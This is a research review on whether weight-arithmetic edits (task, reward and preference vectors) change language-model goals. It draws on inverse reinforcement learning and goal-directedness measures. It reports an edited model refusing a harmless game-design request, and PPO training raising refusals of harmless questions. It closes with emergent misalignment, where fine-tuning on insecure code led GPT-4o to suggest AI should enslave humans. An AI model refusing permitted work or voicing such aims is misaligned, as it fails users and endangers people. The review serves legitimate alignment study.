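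In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. These results could have arisen because the model had come to value keys, planned badly, or assumed that a key meant there was a door. The model also made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, so Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

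### Watching the same agent in different surroundings

Most people would immediately rule out the perverse planner. If we assume that an agent chooses well, we can learn a lot about its reward from its behaviour in several environments.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates this with a maze. From every starting point, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on one of those paths. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows roughly how much less it likes y.

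They then imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states until it's clear which state it likes best and which least. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows how much it values that state. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. In a simulation where the experimenter could only build walls, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5. After 25 well-chosen mazes, the largest error was about 0.27.

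Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that doesn't always take the best action but takes better ones more often, according to an exact formula. For a single environment, they show that a reward f produces the observed behaviour exactly when

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′. The sum runs over all states s′. The number λ measures how random the agent's choices are, and γ measures how much it values the future. The function v gives the long-run value of each state. The observed behaviour places no restriction on v, so an agent that walks into a room may value the room itself or something better that it can reach from there.

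A second environment gives a second equation for the same f. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, only one f satisfies both equations, up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express "sufficiently different" as a checkable condition on the rank of a matrix. They also prove that if some variable changes independently of everything the agent does, no number of environments will fully identify the reward. For example, a mouse may prefer days when the cheese is on the left, but if it can't affect which side the cheese is on, its behaviour won't show that preference.

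| Result | What it assumes about the agent | What the experimenter changes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Always chooses optimally; its reward depends only on the state | Any dynamics at all, in the strongest version | The scale and zero point of the reward, and whether the agent cares about anything |
| Cao and colleagues | Follows the formula exactly, with a known λ | Two sufficiently different environments or discount rates | The zero point |
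| Rolland and colleagues | The same | Two or more environments | The zero point, and more if some variable is outside the agent's control |

All three also assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. In Amin and Singh's model, an agent with no preferences can do anything without choosing badly, so no behaviour proves that an edited agent has a goal. In Cao and colleagues' model, such an agent picks every action equally often, so an edit that removed an agent's goal would visibly change its behaviour.

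### What the assumptions cost

None of these experiments rules out the reversed pair (−p, −R), because it produces the same behaviour as (p, R) in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about Amin and Singh's method in particular. Assuming that the agent chooses well would rule out the reversed pair, but an engineer can't assume this when testing whether an edit damaged the system's competence.

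Still, the assumption is partly testable. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no single reward fits the behaviour in both environments. This would often happen if an edit had scrambled the planner, and the engineer could then reject the idea that an intact planner was pursuing a new goal. Testing in several environments can therefore refute the goal reading, but it can't confirm it, because a consistently perverse planner could produce the same behaviour.

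Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet Amin and Singh's assumptions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the usual identification results do not hold when an agent can tell it is being evaluated and the evaluator sees only limited behaviour.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a competent agent with a known goal can be hard to predict. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on the patient's blood pressure. The system knows exactly how each treatment turns out among ordinary patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models of the disease can agree on everything one could observe in ordinary patients and still disagree about these new ones. One model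 gives the treatments average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.8, so the system's choice depends on which model it has learned. An edit that replaced one model with the other would not change its choices for ordinary patients, but for the new patients it would look like a change of preference.

Behaviour can still be informative in practice. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) told a language model to play characters with one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed). Classifiers that saw only the characters' behaviour identified the motive 98–100% of the time. They did much worse at identifying which of nine moral outlooks a character had, succeeding 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. But in these tests the classifiers had learned from labelled examples, the list of candidates was short, and one model with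 one set of abilities played every character. The classifiers did worse when a different model played the characters. An edited network is also a different model, so a classifier trained on the unedited network's behaviour might misclassify it.

### Scoring a mouse

A short list of candidate goals makes the problem manageable, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, provide a way to score each candidate. Following Dennett, they count a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares the predictions from a utility function U with blind guessing:

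MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

D stands for each decision, Pa_D for what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The predictions π′ come from imaginary agents that pursue U with various degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, such an agent chooses option d in situation s with probability

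π′(d | s) = e^(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ e^(β E[U | d′, s])

β measures how reliably the agent pursues U. The agent chooses at random when β = 0, nearly always takes the best option when β is large and positive, and prefers the worst option when β is negative.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves one way. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then

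0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the prediction is perfect, so its log-probability is 0 and the MEG is 0.69, the maximum with two options.

The two mice have the same goal, but one reaches it more reliably, so MEG doesn't separate how strongly a system pursues a goal from how good it is at achieving it. An edit that lowers the score could have reduced either one. The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even perfect policies scored lower, because an easy goal is more likely to be reached by accident.

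In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead propose measuring how much more likely a policy is to arise from nearly optimising a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random. This tests whether a policy seems to pursue some goal but does not identify the goal, so an edit could replace one goal with another without changing the score.

### Three edits

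MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss model editing, so the edits below and their scores are hypothetical. Each edit starts from the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8.

After edit A, the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.2. After edit B it moves at random. After edit C it always goes left, wherever the cheese is. The table also includes scores for a second candidate goal, whose utility is +1 if the mouse ends up on the left and −1 if it ends up on the right.

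| Mouse | How often it gets the cheese | MEG for cheese | MEG for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
| A: avoids cheese | 20% | 0.19 | 0 |
| B: moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C: always goes left | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

Edit A leaves the cheese score unchanged, because a prediction with β = −log 2 fits the new mouse as well as β = log 2 fitted the old one. To fix this, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than a random one. With this change, the mouse scores −0.19 after edit A.

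Edits B and C look identical to anyone who counts only cheese. The mouse that always goes left and the mouse that moves at random both get the cheese half the time, and both have a cheese score of zero. Only someone who thought to test for "left" would notice that the first mouse's behaviour is perfectly regular.

A high score for "left" can also mislead. The mouse may have the goal of being on the left, or it may just choose the left action regardless of where it ends up. Both produce the same behaviour in this environment. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the candidate goals include doing whatever the system already does, any system with a fixed response to each input gets the maximum score for that goal.

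### Swapping the controls

We could then put the mice in a second environment, where the left button moves the mouse right and the right button moves it left, and let them practise until a normal mouse would have noticed the reversal.

The reason for changing the controls rather than the colour of the floor comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can't see the cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse moves the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way, so aiming right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse moved as intended only 25% of the time, aiming left would get it the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and knows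 about the ice should then switch to aiming left.

The next table gives scores for both environments together, using a single value of β and the signed version of MEG. It includes three readings of edit A and two of edit C.

| Reading | Normal controls | Swapped controls | MEG for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: wants to avoid cheese | Gets cheese 20% | Gets cheese 20% | −0.19 for cheese |
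| A2: follows a fixed rule, usually pressing the button on the side away from the cheese | Gets cheese 20% | Gets cheese 80% | 0 for cheese |
| A3: wants cheese, but each button press comes out reversed | Gets cheese 20% | Gets cheese 20% | −0.19 for cheese |
| C1: wants to be on the left | Ends up left 100% | Ends up left 100% | 0.69 for "left" |
| C2: always presses the left button | Ends up left 100% | Ends up left 0% | 0 for "left" |

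Swapping the controls separates the two readings of edit C. It also shows that A2, a reversed output mapping that ties what the mouse sees directly to a button, is not a goal of avoiding the cheese, because the A2 mouse starts getting the cheese after the swap. The swap still doesn't distinguish A1 from A3.

The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by their definition, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They say the same of most trained reinforcement-learning policies, whose weights no longer change. A mouse that wanted to be on the left but didn't know about the swap would press left and end up on the right, just like C2. One should therefore check that the unedited system adapts before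 drawing conclusions from an edited system's failure to do so.

Edit B gains nothing from the swap, because the mouse still moves randomly. It may have lost its interest in cheese, its ability to recognise cheese, or its ability to steer. Offering it water would help distinguish these possibilities. If it reaches water as reliably as it used to reach cheese, it can still steer. If it can also learn that cheese marks the side where the water is, it can still recognise cheese, and loss of interest becomes the best remaining explanation.

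### What subtraction should do

If negation (subtracting a task vector) reverses a goal, the edited system should competently pursue the opposite goal. It should miss the original outcome more often than a random system would, even when the controls or the layout change. If negation deletes a competence, the system should perform at chance on the original goal and get worse at other goals that need the same competence. If negation removes the goal without reversing it, the system should also perform at chance, but only on that goal.

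With λ = 1, subtracting τ from the fine-tuned weights restores the pre-trained network and its original behaviour. Only subtracting τ from the pre-trained weights moves beyond them, and a toy agent shows why the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose the agent scores each square as w × k if it has cheese and 0 otherwise, then moves to the square with the highest score. The strength of its cheese detector is k, and w is how much it values what it detects.

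Suppose one such agent starts with k = 1 and w = 0, so it detects cheese but gives it no value. Fine-tuning raises w to 1. Subtracting the vector from the starting weights gives w = −1, and the agent avoids cheese with its planning intact, which is a true reversal of the goal. Suppose another starts with w = 1 and k = 0, so it values cheese but can't detect it. Fine-tuning raises k to 1, and subtraction gives k = −1. This agent's score for cheese is also −1, so it avoids cheese too, although the edit changed only its detector. Chance behaviour after such a subtraction is therefore good evidence against a reversed goal, but avoidance is only weak evidence for one, because subtracting a competence can push it below zero and also cause avoidance.

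A reversed output mapping can produce the same avoidance. With two options, changing the sign of U in the formula for π′ gives the left button the probability that the right button had before, and so does swapping the buttons. The two changes give identical probabilities for every value of β, so no number of one-step trials can distinguish them. This is why A1 and A3 stay tied even when the controls change.

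A task with several steps can help distinguish a changed goal from a changed competence. In one such task, a dead end is one step to the right of the mouse, the cheese is two steps to its left, and the square between the mouse and the cheese opens onto a tunnel that leads far away. A mouse that wants to get as far from the cheese as possible should step towards it and then take the tunnel. A mouse that wants the cheese but whose moves come out reversed will go into the dead end and stay there unless it learns to correct for the reversal. A short-sighted mouse that dislikes cheese would also end up in the dead end, so the unedited mouse should first show that it can make a detour to reach something it wants.

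Testing the mouse with another goal, such as water, helps here too. Reversed presses would send it away from both water and cheese, whereas a mouse with only its desire for cheese reversed should still go to water as before. Someone could still say that the mouse wants cheese but has a planner that works for water and fails only for cheese, in every environment. On Dennett's view, that is just a clumsy way of saying that the mouse wants to avoid cheese. Anyone who thinks of a goal as a part of the system would have to look inside the mouse to find out which description is right.

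## Do vectors trained on preferences, values or rewards edit goals?

The edits to CLIP were a weak test of whether weight arithmetic can change a goal, because people don't expect a digit classifier to have one. Other researchers have built vectors from training that looks much more like instilling a goal, using rewards for good summaries, preferences for harmless answers, and rankings that put honesty above justice.

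### Blending models trained on different rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, wanted users to be able to choose a trade-off between several rewards after training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each reward, starting every copy from the same weights θ₀, and then blended the copies:

θ_soup = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N

The λs are zero or positive and sum to 1. Since each θᵢ equals θ₀ + τᵢ, the blend equals θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Nτ_N, which is task arithmetic with vectors trained on rewards instead of labelled data.

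In one experiment, Rame and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA-7B to summarise news stories, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy. Blends of the two models scored above the straight line between the originals' scores. Blending needed only these two training runs and did about as well as the usual alternative, which is to train a new model for every weighting of the two rewards. They compared the methods by the area between each one's best trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news stories, blending scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340. On Reddit posts, blending scored 1.176 and separate training 1.186.

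Another experiment used a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. Its reward was its speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions, which penalises violent movement. A "risky" walker was trained with α = 0 and a "cautious" one with α = 1. Blending them gave a good compromise, though a walker trained directly with α = 0.5 did slightly better. The blend might seem to have a goal somewhere between the risky walker's goal of speed and the cautious walker's goal of speed without strain.

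But blending also worked on models that did the same job and differed in what they were good at. Rame and colleagues took a model that locates objects in pictures from written descriptions, and rewarded one copy for accuracy on small objects and another for accuracy on large ones. Blending the copies traded accuracy on one size for accuracy on the other. A successful blend therefore doesn't show whether the rewards instilled different goals or different skills.

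According to Rame and colleagues, blending works because it approximates averaging the models' predictions, as adding CLIP's vectors did. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead add up the scores that several policies, one per reward, give to each possible next word. Users can adjust the trade-off between rewards while the model runs, as they can with blended weights. Since this works without blending weights, an adjustable trade-off is only weak evidence that the weights contain separable goals.

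Later work also found cases where blending weights does badly. *Bone Soups* (2025) shows that blending models trained on single rewards doesn't reliably come close to the best model for a mixture of those rewards. It gets better results by training each model on a mixture before blending them. *Merge and Guide* (2025) finds that a model trained on one reward isn't always the best model even by that reward. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) reports that blending very different specialist models can produce a model that does poorly on every objective.

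In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) applied weight arithmetic to what looks like a flawed goal. They trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs for coding competitions. A strict reward required a program to pass every test. A loose reward counted only the tests with small inputs, so slow brute-force programs could earn it too. They computed v = θ_loose − θ_strict and extrapolated along this vector, moving the strict model further from the loose one. On hard problems, its programs exceeded the time or memory limit less often but gave wrong answers more often, and the share of problems solved barely changed. On 141 problems that both the strict model and an extrapolated one solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. When they pushed the edit much further, the model often failed to produce a usable program.

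The edit may have made the model care more about efficiency, or it may have strengthened a habit of using clever algorithms whether or not the problem needs them. If the problem specified that all inputs would be small, a model aiming to pass the tests could go back to simple programs, while a model acting out of habit would keep using clever algorithms. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a test.

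### Why a reward is not yet a goal

The goal reading of these experiments assumes that a policy trained on a reward pursues that reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this confuses what reward does in training with what the trained system wants. He concentrates on policy-gradient methods, the family that Rame and colleagues used for their summaries. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, changes the weights after an action a in situation s by an amount proportional to

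R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The reward R is only a multiplier that determines how far the weights move along that direction, or whether they move the opposite way. The direction depends on the network and the action it just took. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses needn't create any interest in the button, because they strengthen whatever computations led to the rubbish going in the bin, which may include recognising rubbish and reaching for it.

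Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care mainly about it. His argument doesn't rule out agents that come to value reward or their grader's approval, and he expects some to do so weakly. One reply to the essay points out that gradient descent is a search for policies that achieve a lot of reward. Such a search can still produce an agent that doesn't value reward, as it did with the coin agent.

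*Two notions of a goal* adds that people learn from feedback while they act on their goals, whereas a network with fixed weights only acts. Reward no longer updates the network, so only the goals it has already learned, if any, guide its actions.

As with the reward for the coin, a reward model's description can be a poor guide to what a policy learns. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against three reward models that were all supposed to measure the general quality of a reply. Llama learned to be more accurate and use a richer vocabulary from one, to hedge on controversial subjects from another, and to refuse from the third.

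In the most extreme case, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with rewards decided by coin tosses. The prompts told the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, but contained a string of random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on real maths problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction prompted useful behaviour that the model already had, and that some of the random updates happened to reinforce it. The gains were erratic, and the average in a related set of 16 runs was only 13.7 points. Still, the vector from the best run would contain a large improvement in mathematics, although the reward had nothing to do with mathematics and gave the model no outcome to pursue.

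### Helpful minus unhelpful

A preference vector compares a model trained toward a preference with one trained away from it. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, started with a dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers, judging separately which was more helpful and which was more harmless. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, let

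m = log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)]

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The loss falls as m rises, so training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Liang and colleagues then swapped the labels, which changes m to −m, and trained a second model to prefer the worse answers. The preference vector is the difference between the two models:

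φ = θ₊ − θ₋

They made one vector for helpfulness and one for harmlessness and added both to the starting model, each with a strength of 1.

Subtracting the opposite model cancels what both models learned from the data, such as its typical subjects and the length of its answers, which an ordinary task vector would keep. If the two models' changes from the starting model, τ₊ and τ₋, were exact opposites, their cosine would be −1, but Liang and colleagues found cosines between −0.47 and −0.71 across three models. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the shared part, ½(τ₊ + τ₋), accounts for a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the squared length, which gives a rough estimate of 14% to 27% here. Using the full difference also worked better than adding τ₊ alone, raising the harmlessness score for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.27 to 3.25.

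The next table compares preference vectors with a rewarded soup that Liang and colleagues trained as a baseline. The first three rows are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Preference vectors | Rewarded soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Harmlessness, scored by a cost model | 3.25 | 5.57 |
| Refusal score on 817 harmless questions (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Share of human comparisons won on helpfulness | 78% | 38% |
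| Share of human comparisons won on harmlessness | 52% | 59% |

Raising the strength of either vector from −1 to 1 smoothly raised its score. Liang and colleagues also added vectors for honesty and for emotional support. All four scores stayed above those of the starting model, but the vectors interfered with one another. Adding the emotional-support vector to a model that already had the other three lowered its honesty score from 0.35 to −0.07.

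These results are impressive for a method that needs no further training once the vectors exist. They show that weight arithmetic can adjust how a model answers a wide range of questions, which is a broader change than giving kings a new label. It is harder to tell whether the model now aims to help people or prevent harm, because every measure in the table scores a single answer. For example, a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing often, without any concern for what happens to anyone.

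When Liang and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the harmlessness score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but its refusal score on harmless questions also rose, from 0.10 to 0.70. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound harmful rather than to prevent harm. A single example from the DPO version also suggests this. Asked how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store, the model with both vectors replies that one can't design a game with cruel behaviour, "simulated or otherwise". A system trying to prevent harm would have little reason to refuse this request, so the refusal is better explained by a learned reaction to words about crime.

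### Reversing honesty over justice

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, came closer to subtracting a value. They built 12,000 moral dilemmas, 4,000 for each pairing of honesty, justice and autonomy. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. Each dilemma has one option for each of its two values, and the model must answer with a single letter. Agarwal and Choudhury used the English originals and translations into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese.

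Agarwal and Choudhury used the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. Before fine-tuning, both mostly picked whichever option came first. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each ranking with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to some of the weights instead of changing all of them. A copy trained to put honesty over justice was never told this rule and had to infer it from the correct answers. The fine-tuned copies chose correctly at least 98% of the time on new generated dilemmas and more than 90% of the time on 60 written by people, so they had evidently learned something more general than the wording of the generated stories.

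Agarwal and Choudhury next tried to reverse a ranking by plain negation, subtracting the honesty-over-justice vector from the original model. The resulting model gave "invalid and garbage responses". According to them, fine-tuning had taught the model to follow the answering instructions as well as to prefer honesty, and negation reversed both.

Their solution has four steps.

1. Compute the ordinary task vector Δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ for the model that puts honesty over justice.
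2. Take two models trained on another pair of values in opposite orders, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice. Average their task vectors to get Δ_instr = ½(Δ₂ + Δ₂′). The opposite preferences should cancel and leave what both models learned about answering.
3. Remove the part of Δ₁ that lies along this average. With α = (Δ₁ · Δ_instr) / ‖Δ_instr‖², the remainder is Δ_pref = Δ₁ − αΔ_instr.
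4. Subtract the remainder from the original model and add the instruction vector: θ_new = θ₀ + γ₁Δ_instr − γ₂Δ_pref.

A network with three weights shows why this helps. Suppose the first weight controls whether the model answers properly, the second how far it favours honesty over justice, and the third how far it favours justice over autonomy. Let Δ₁ = (1, 0.5, 0), Δ₂ = (1, 0, 0.5) and Δ₂′ = (1, 0, −0.5). Plain negation adds (−1, −0.5, 0), which reverses the preference but damages the ability to answer. The average of Δ₂ and Δ₂′ is (1, 0, 0), and subtracting it from Δ₁ gives Δ_pref = (0, 0.5, 0). With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5, the edit adds (0.5, −0.25, 0), so the model answers properly and favours justice over honesty.

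Substituting step 3 into step 4 gives a simpler description of the method:

θ_new = θ₀ − γ₂Δ₁ + (γ₁ + γ₂α)Δ_instr

This is plain negation plus some instruction-following. Agarwal and Choudhury chose γ₁ and γ₂ by trying many settings on held-out dilemmas labelled with the reversed ranking, so a search that skipped step 3 could have found the same models. Their success therefore shows that a ranking can be reversed while the model keeps answering properly, but not that step 3 isolated a pure value.

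The paper reports success as the edited model's accuracy divided by that of a model fine-tuned directly on the reversed ranking. For the 1B model, this was at least 93% on justice and autonomy and at least 80% on the other two pairs. For the 3B model, the paper's summaries differ slightly. The results section gives at least 98% on two pairs and 85% on the third, in Hindi only. A later section gives at least 97% everywhere except honesty and justice in Hindi, and the conclusion gives at least 96% in most cases.

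These percentages overstate the results because random guessing, at 50% accuracy, would already retain about 51% of full fine-tuning's 98% accuracy. Retaining 80% means an accuracy of about 78%, only about three-fifths of the way from guessing to full fine-tuning. The 3B results are still strong after accounting for this.

This reversal doesn't show that the model's values changed, because with only two options, a reversed output mapping would produce the same answers, as it did for the mouse. One could check for this with a control task in the same format, such as asking which of two numbers is larger. If the edited model picked the smaller number, the edit would have reversed its output mapping. A correct answer would rule out a general reversal of letters, though the edit might still reverse them only for dilemmas. Agarwal and Choudhury don't report a control task.

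### Honesty over justice, justice over autonomy

Agarwal and Choudhury also ran a second, stricter test. Someone who puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should also put honesty above autonomy. The test combined the vectors for the first two rankings and checked whether the model's choices followed the third. Even after an extensive search for the best vector strengths, the choices were close to random.

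If the edited model had ranked all three values on one scale, its choices between honesty and autonomy should have been far from random. Suppose each value has a strength, and the odds of choosing one value over another depend on the difference between their strengths. Multiplying the odds for the first two rankings then gives the odds for honesty over autonomy. A model that followed each of the first two rankings 98% of the time would have odds of 49 to 1 on each, and so 2,401 to 1 for honesty over autonomy.

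Without training, the choices of a larger model, GPT-5-mini, come much closer to this pattern. Given the English dilemmas without any ranking, it chose honesty over justice 56.8% of the time and justice over autonomy 69.5% of the time. Multiplying the corresponding odds predicts that it would choose honesty over autonomy 75% of the time, and it did so 70% of the time. Its choices fit the same order in all five languages.

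Agarwal and Choudhury attribute the failure to the vectors being nearly perpendicular, at more than 80° apart. But perpendicular vectors can combine well. Suppose three weights represent the strengths of honesty, justice and autonomy. If the first round of training raises only honesty and the second raises only justice, the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular. Doubling the first and adding the second gives (2, 1, 0), which puts all three values in the right order. If each round also lowers the losing value, the vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). These are 120° apart, and their sum, (1, 0, −1), still puts honesty above autonomy.

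A wide angle between two vectors doesn't show that they carry different preferences. When Liang and colleagues trained the same preference three times with PPO, changing only the random seed, the resulting vectors had average cosines of 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness, or angles of about 75° and 78°. With DPO, the cosines were about 0.999, so the angle depends heavily on the training method. LoRA adds another source of variation, because each add-on starts from random numbers. The 80° can't be interpreted without knowing the angle between two LoRA runs on the same pair of values.

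There are at least three other explanations for the failure.

**The models may never have learned a shared value.** Each copy may have learned a rule for its own kind of dilemma, so that the "justice" that loses to honesty has nothing in common with the "justice" that beats autonomy. The dataset makes this plausible. In the homework story, the teenager wants "to be fair" to the sibling, which sounds like justice, but the label for keeping the secret is autonomy. An automatic checker also proposed changes to about a third of the dilemmas, though some of the labels it flagged were already correct. But even a crude rule such as "choose the option that tells the truth" should carry over from justice to autonomy, so the random choices are a little surprising if this explanation is right.

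Adding the weights may have scrambled values that the separate models had learned. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a merged model whose visual understanding was worse than linear interpolation between its two parent models would predict. But *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that LoRA usually keeps models close enough to merge, even after five times the ideal amount of training. A more mundane possibility is that the combined model went back to picking the first option, as the original Llama did. Because the options were in random order, this would also score about 50%. Counting how often the combined model picked the first option would show whether this happened.

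**One-letter answers can't reveal a goal.** GPT-5-mini's choices followed a consistent order of values in this format, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the random choices. But a consistent order is not a goal, because a model that favours honesty in every dilemma may do nothing to bring about honest outcomes when it has several ways to act. This test can't check for that, since it ends when the model names a letter.

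The most useful further run would be to fine-tune one model on both rankings together and test it on honesty against autonomy, a pair it hasn't seen. Agarwal and Choudhury could compare it with the model made from the combined vectors, since the explanations predict different results. This time, they could also test the combined model on the two pairs its vectors were trained on. Both models should also give some answers in their own words, with human judges deciding which value each answer favors.

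| Explanation | Combined vectors on the two original pairs | Jointly trained model on honesty and autonomy, one letter | The same model in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared value | Follows both rankings | Near random | Near random |
| Adding the weights failed | Near random on at least one | Favours honesty | Favours honesty |
| One-letter answers hide the value | Follows both rankings | Near random | Favours honesty |

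In a fourth possible pattern, the combined vectors follow both original rankings and the jointly trained model favours honesty. That would mean joint training had created a shared scale that the separate runs lacked. One can test for this without new training by giving the existing honesty-over-justice model the dilemmas about honesty and autonomy and seeing whether it chooses honesty more often than the model with the reverse ranking does. If it doesn't, what it learned was specific to dilemmas about justice, so there was no general preference for honesty to combine when the vectors were added.

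## Does the spread of misbehaviour from narrow training show that a task vector can carry a goal?

Agarwal and Choudhury's training examples concerned values, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a dataset that never mentions values can change how a language model behaves on many unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of their later article in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

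Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and it is the best argument that a task vector can carry a goal. The change in behaviour appears across many subjects, as one would expect of a goal, so the vector from this training must carry more than the skill of writing bad code.

The 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Another language model rated each answer in both sets from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a security course. The broad misalignment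 largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

### How well the result replicates

The effect is real but varies greatly between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reproduced it in four model families. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code and stayed at 93.6 after training on secure code. The contrast was smaller for Alibaba's open model Qwen3, whose score fell from 93.1 to 61.0 with insecure code and to 82.1 with secure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

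The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows some behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score for that behaviour is

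Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

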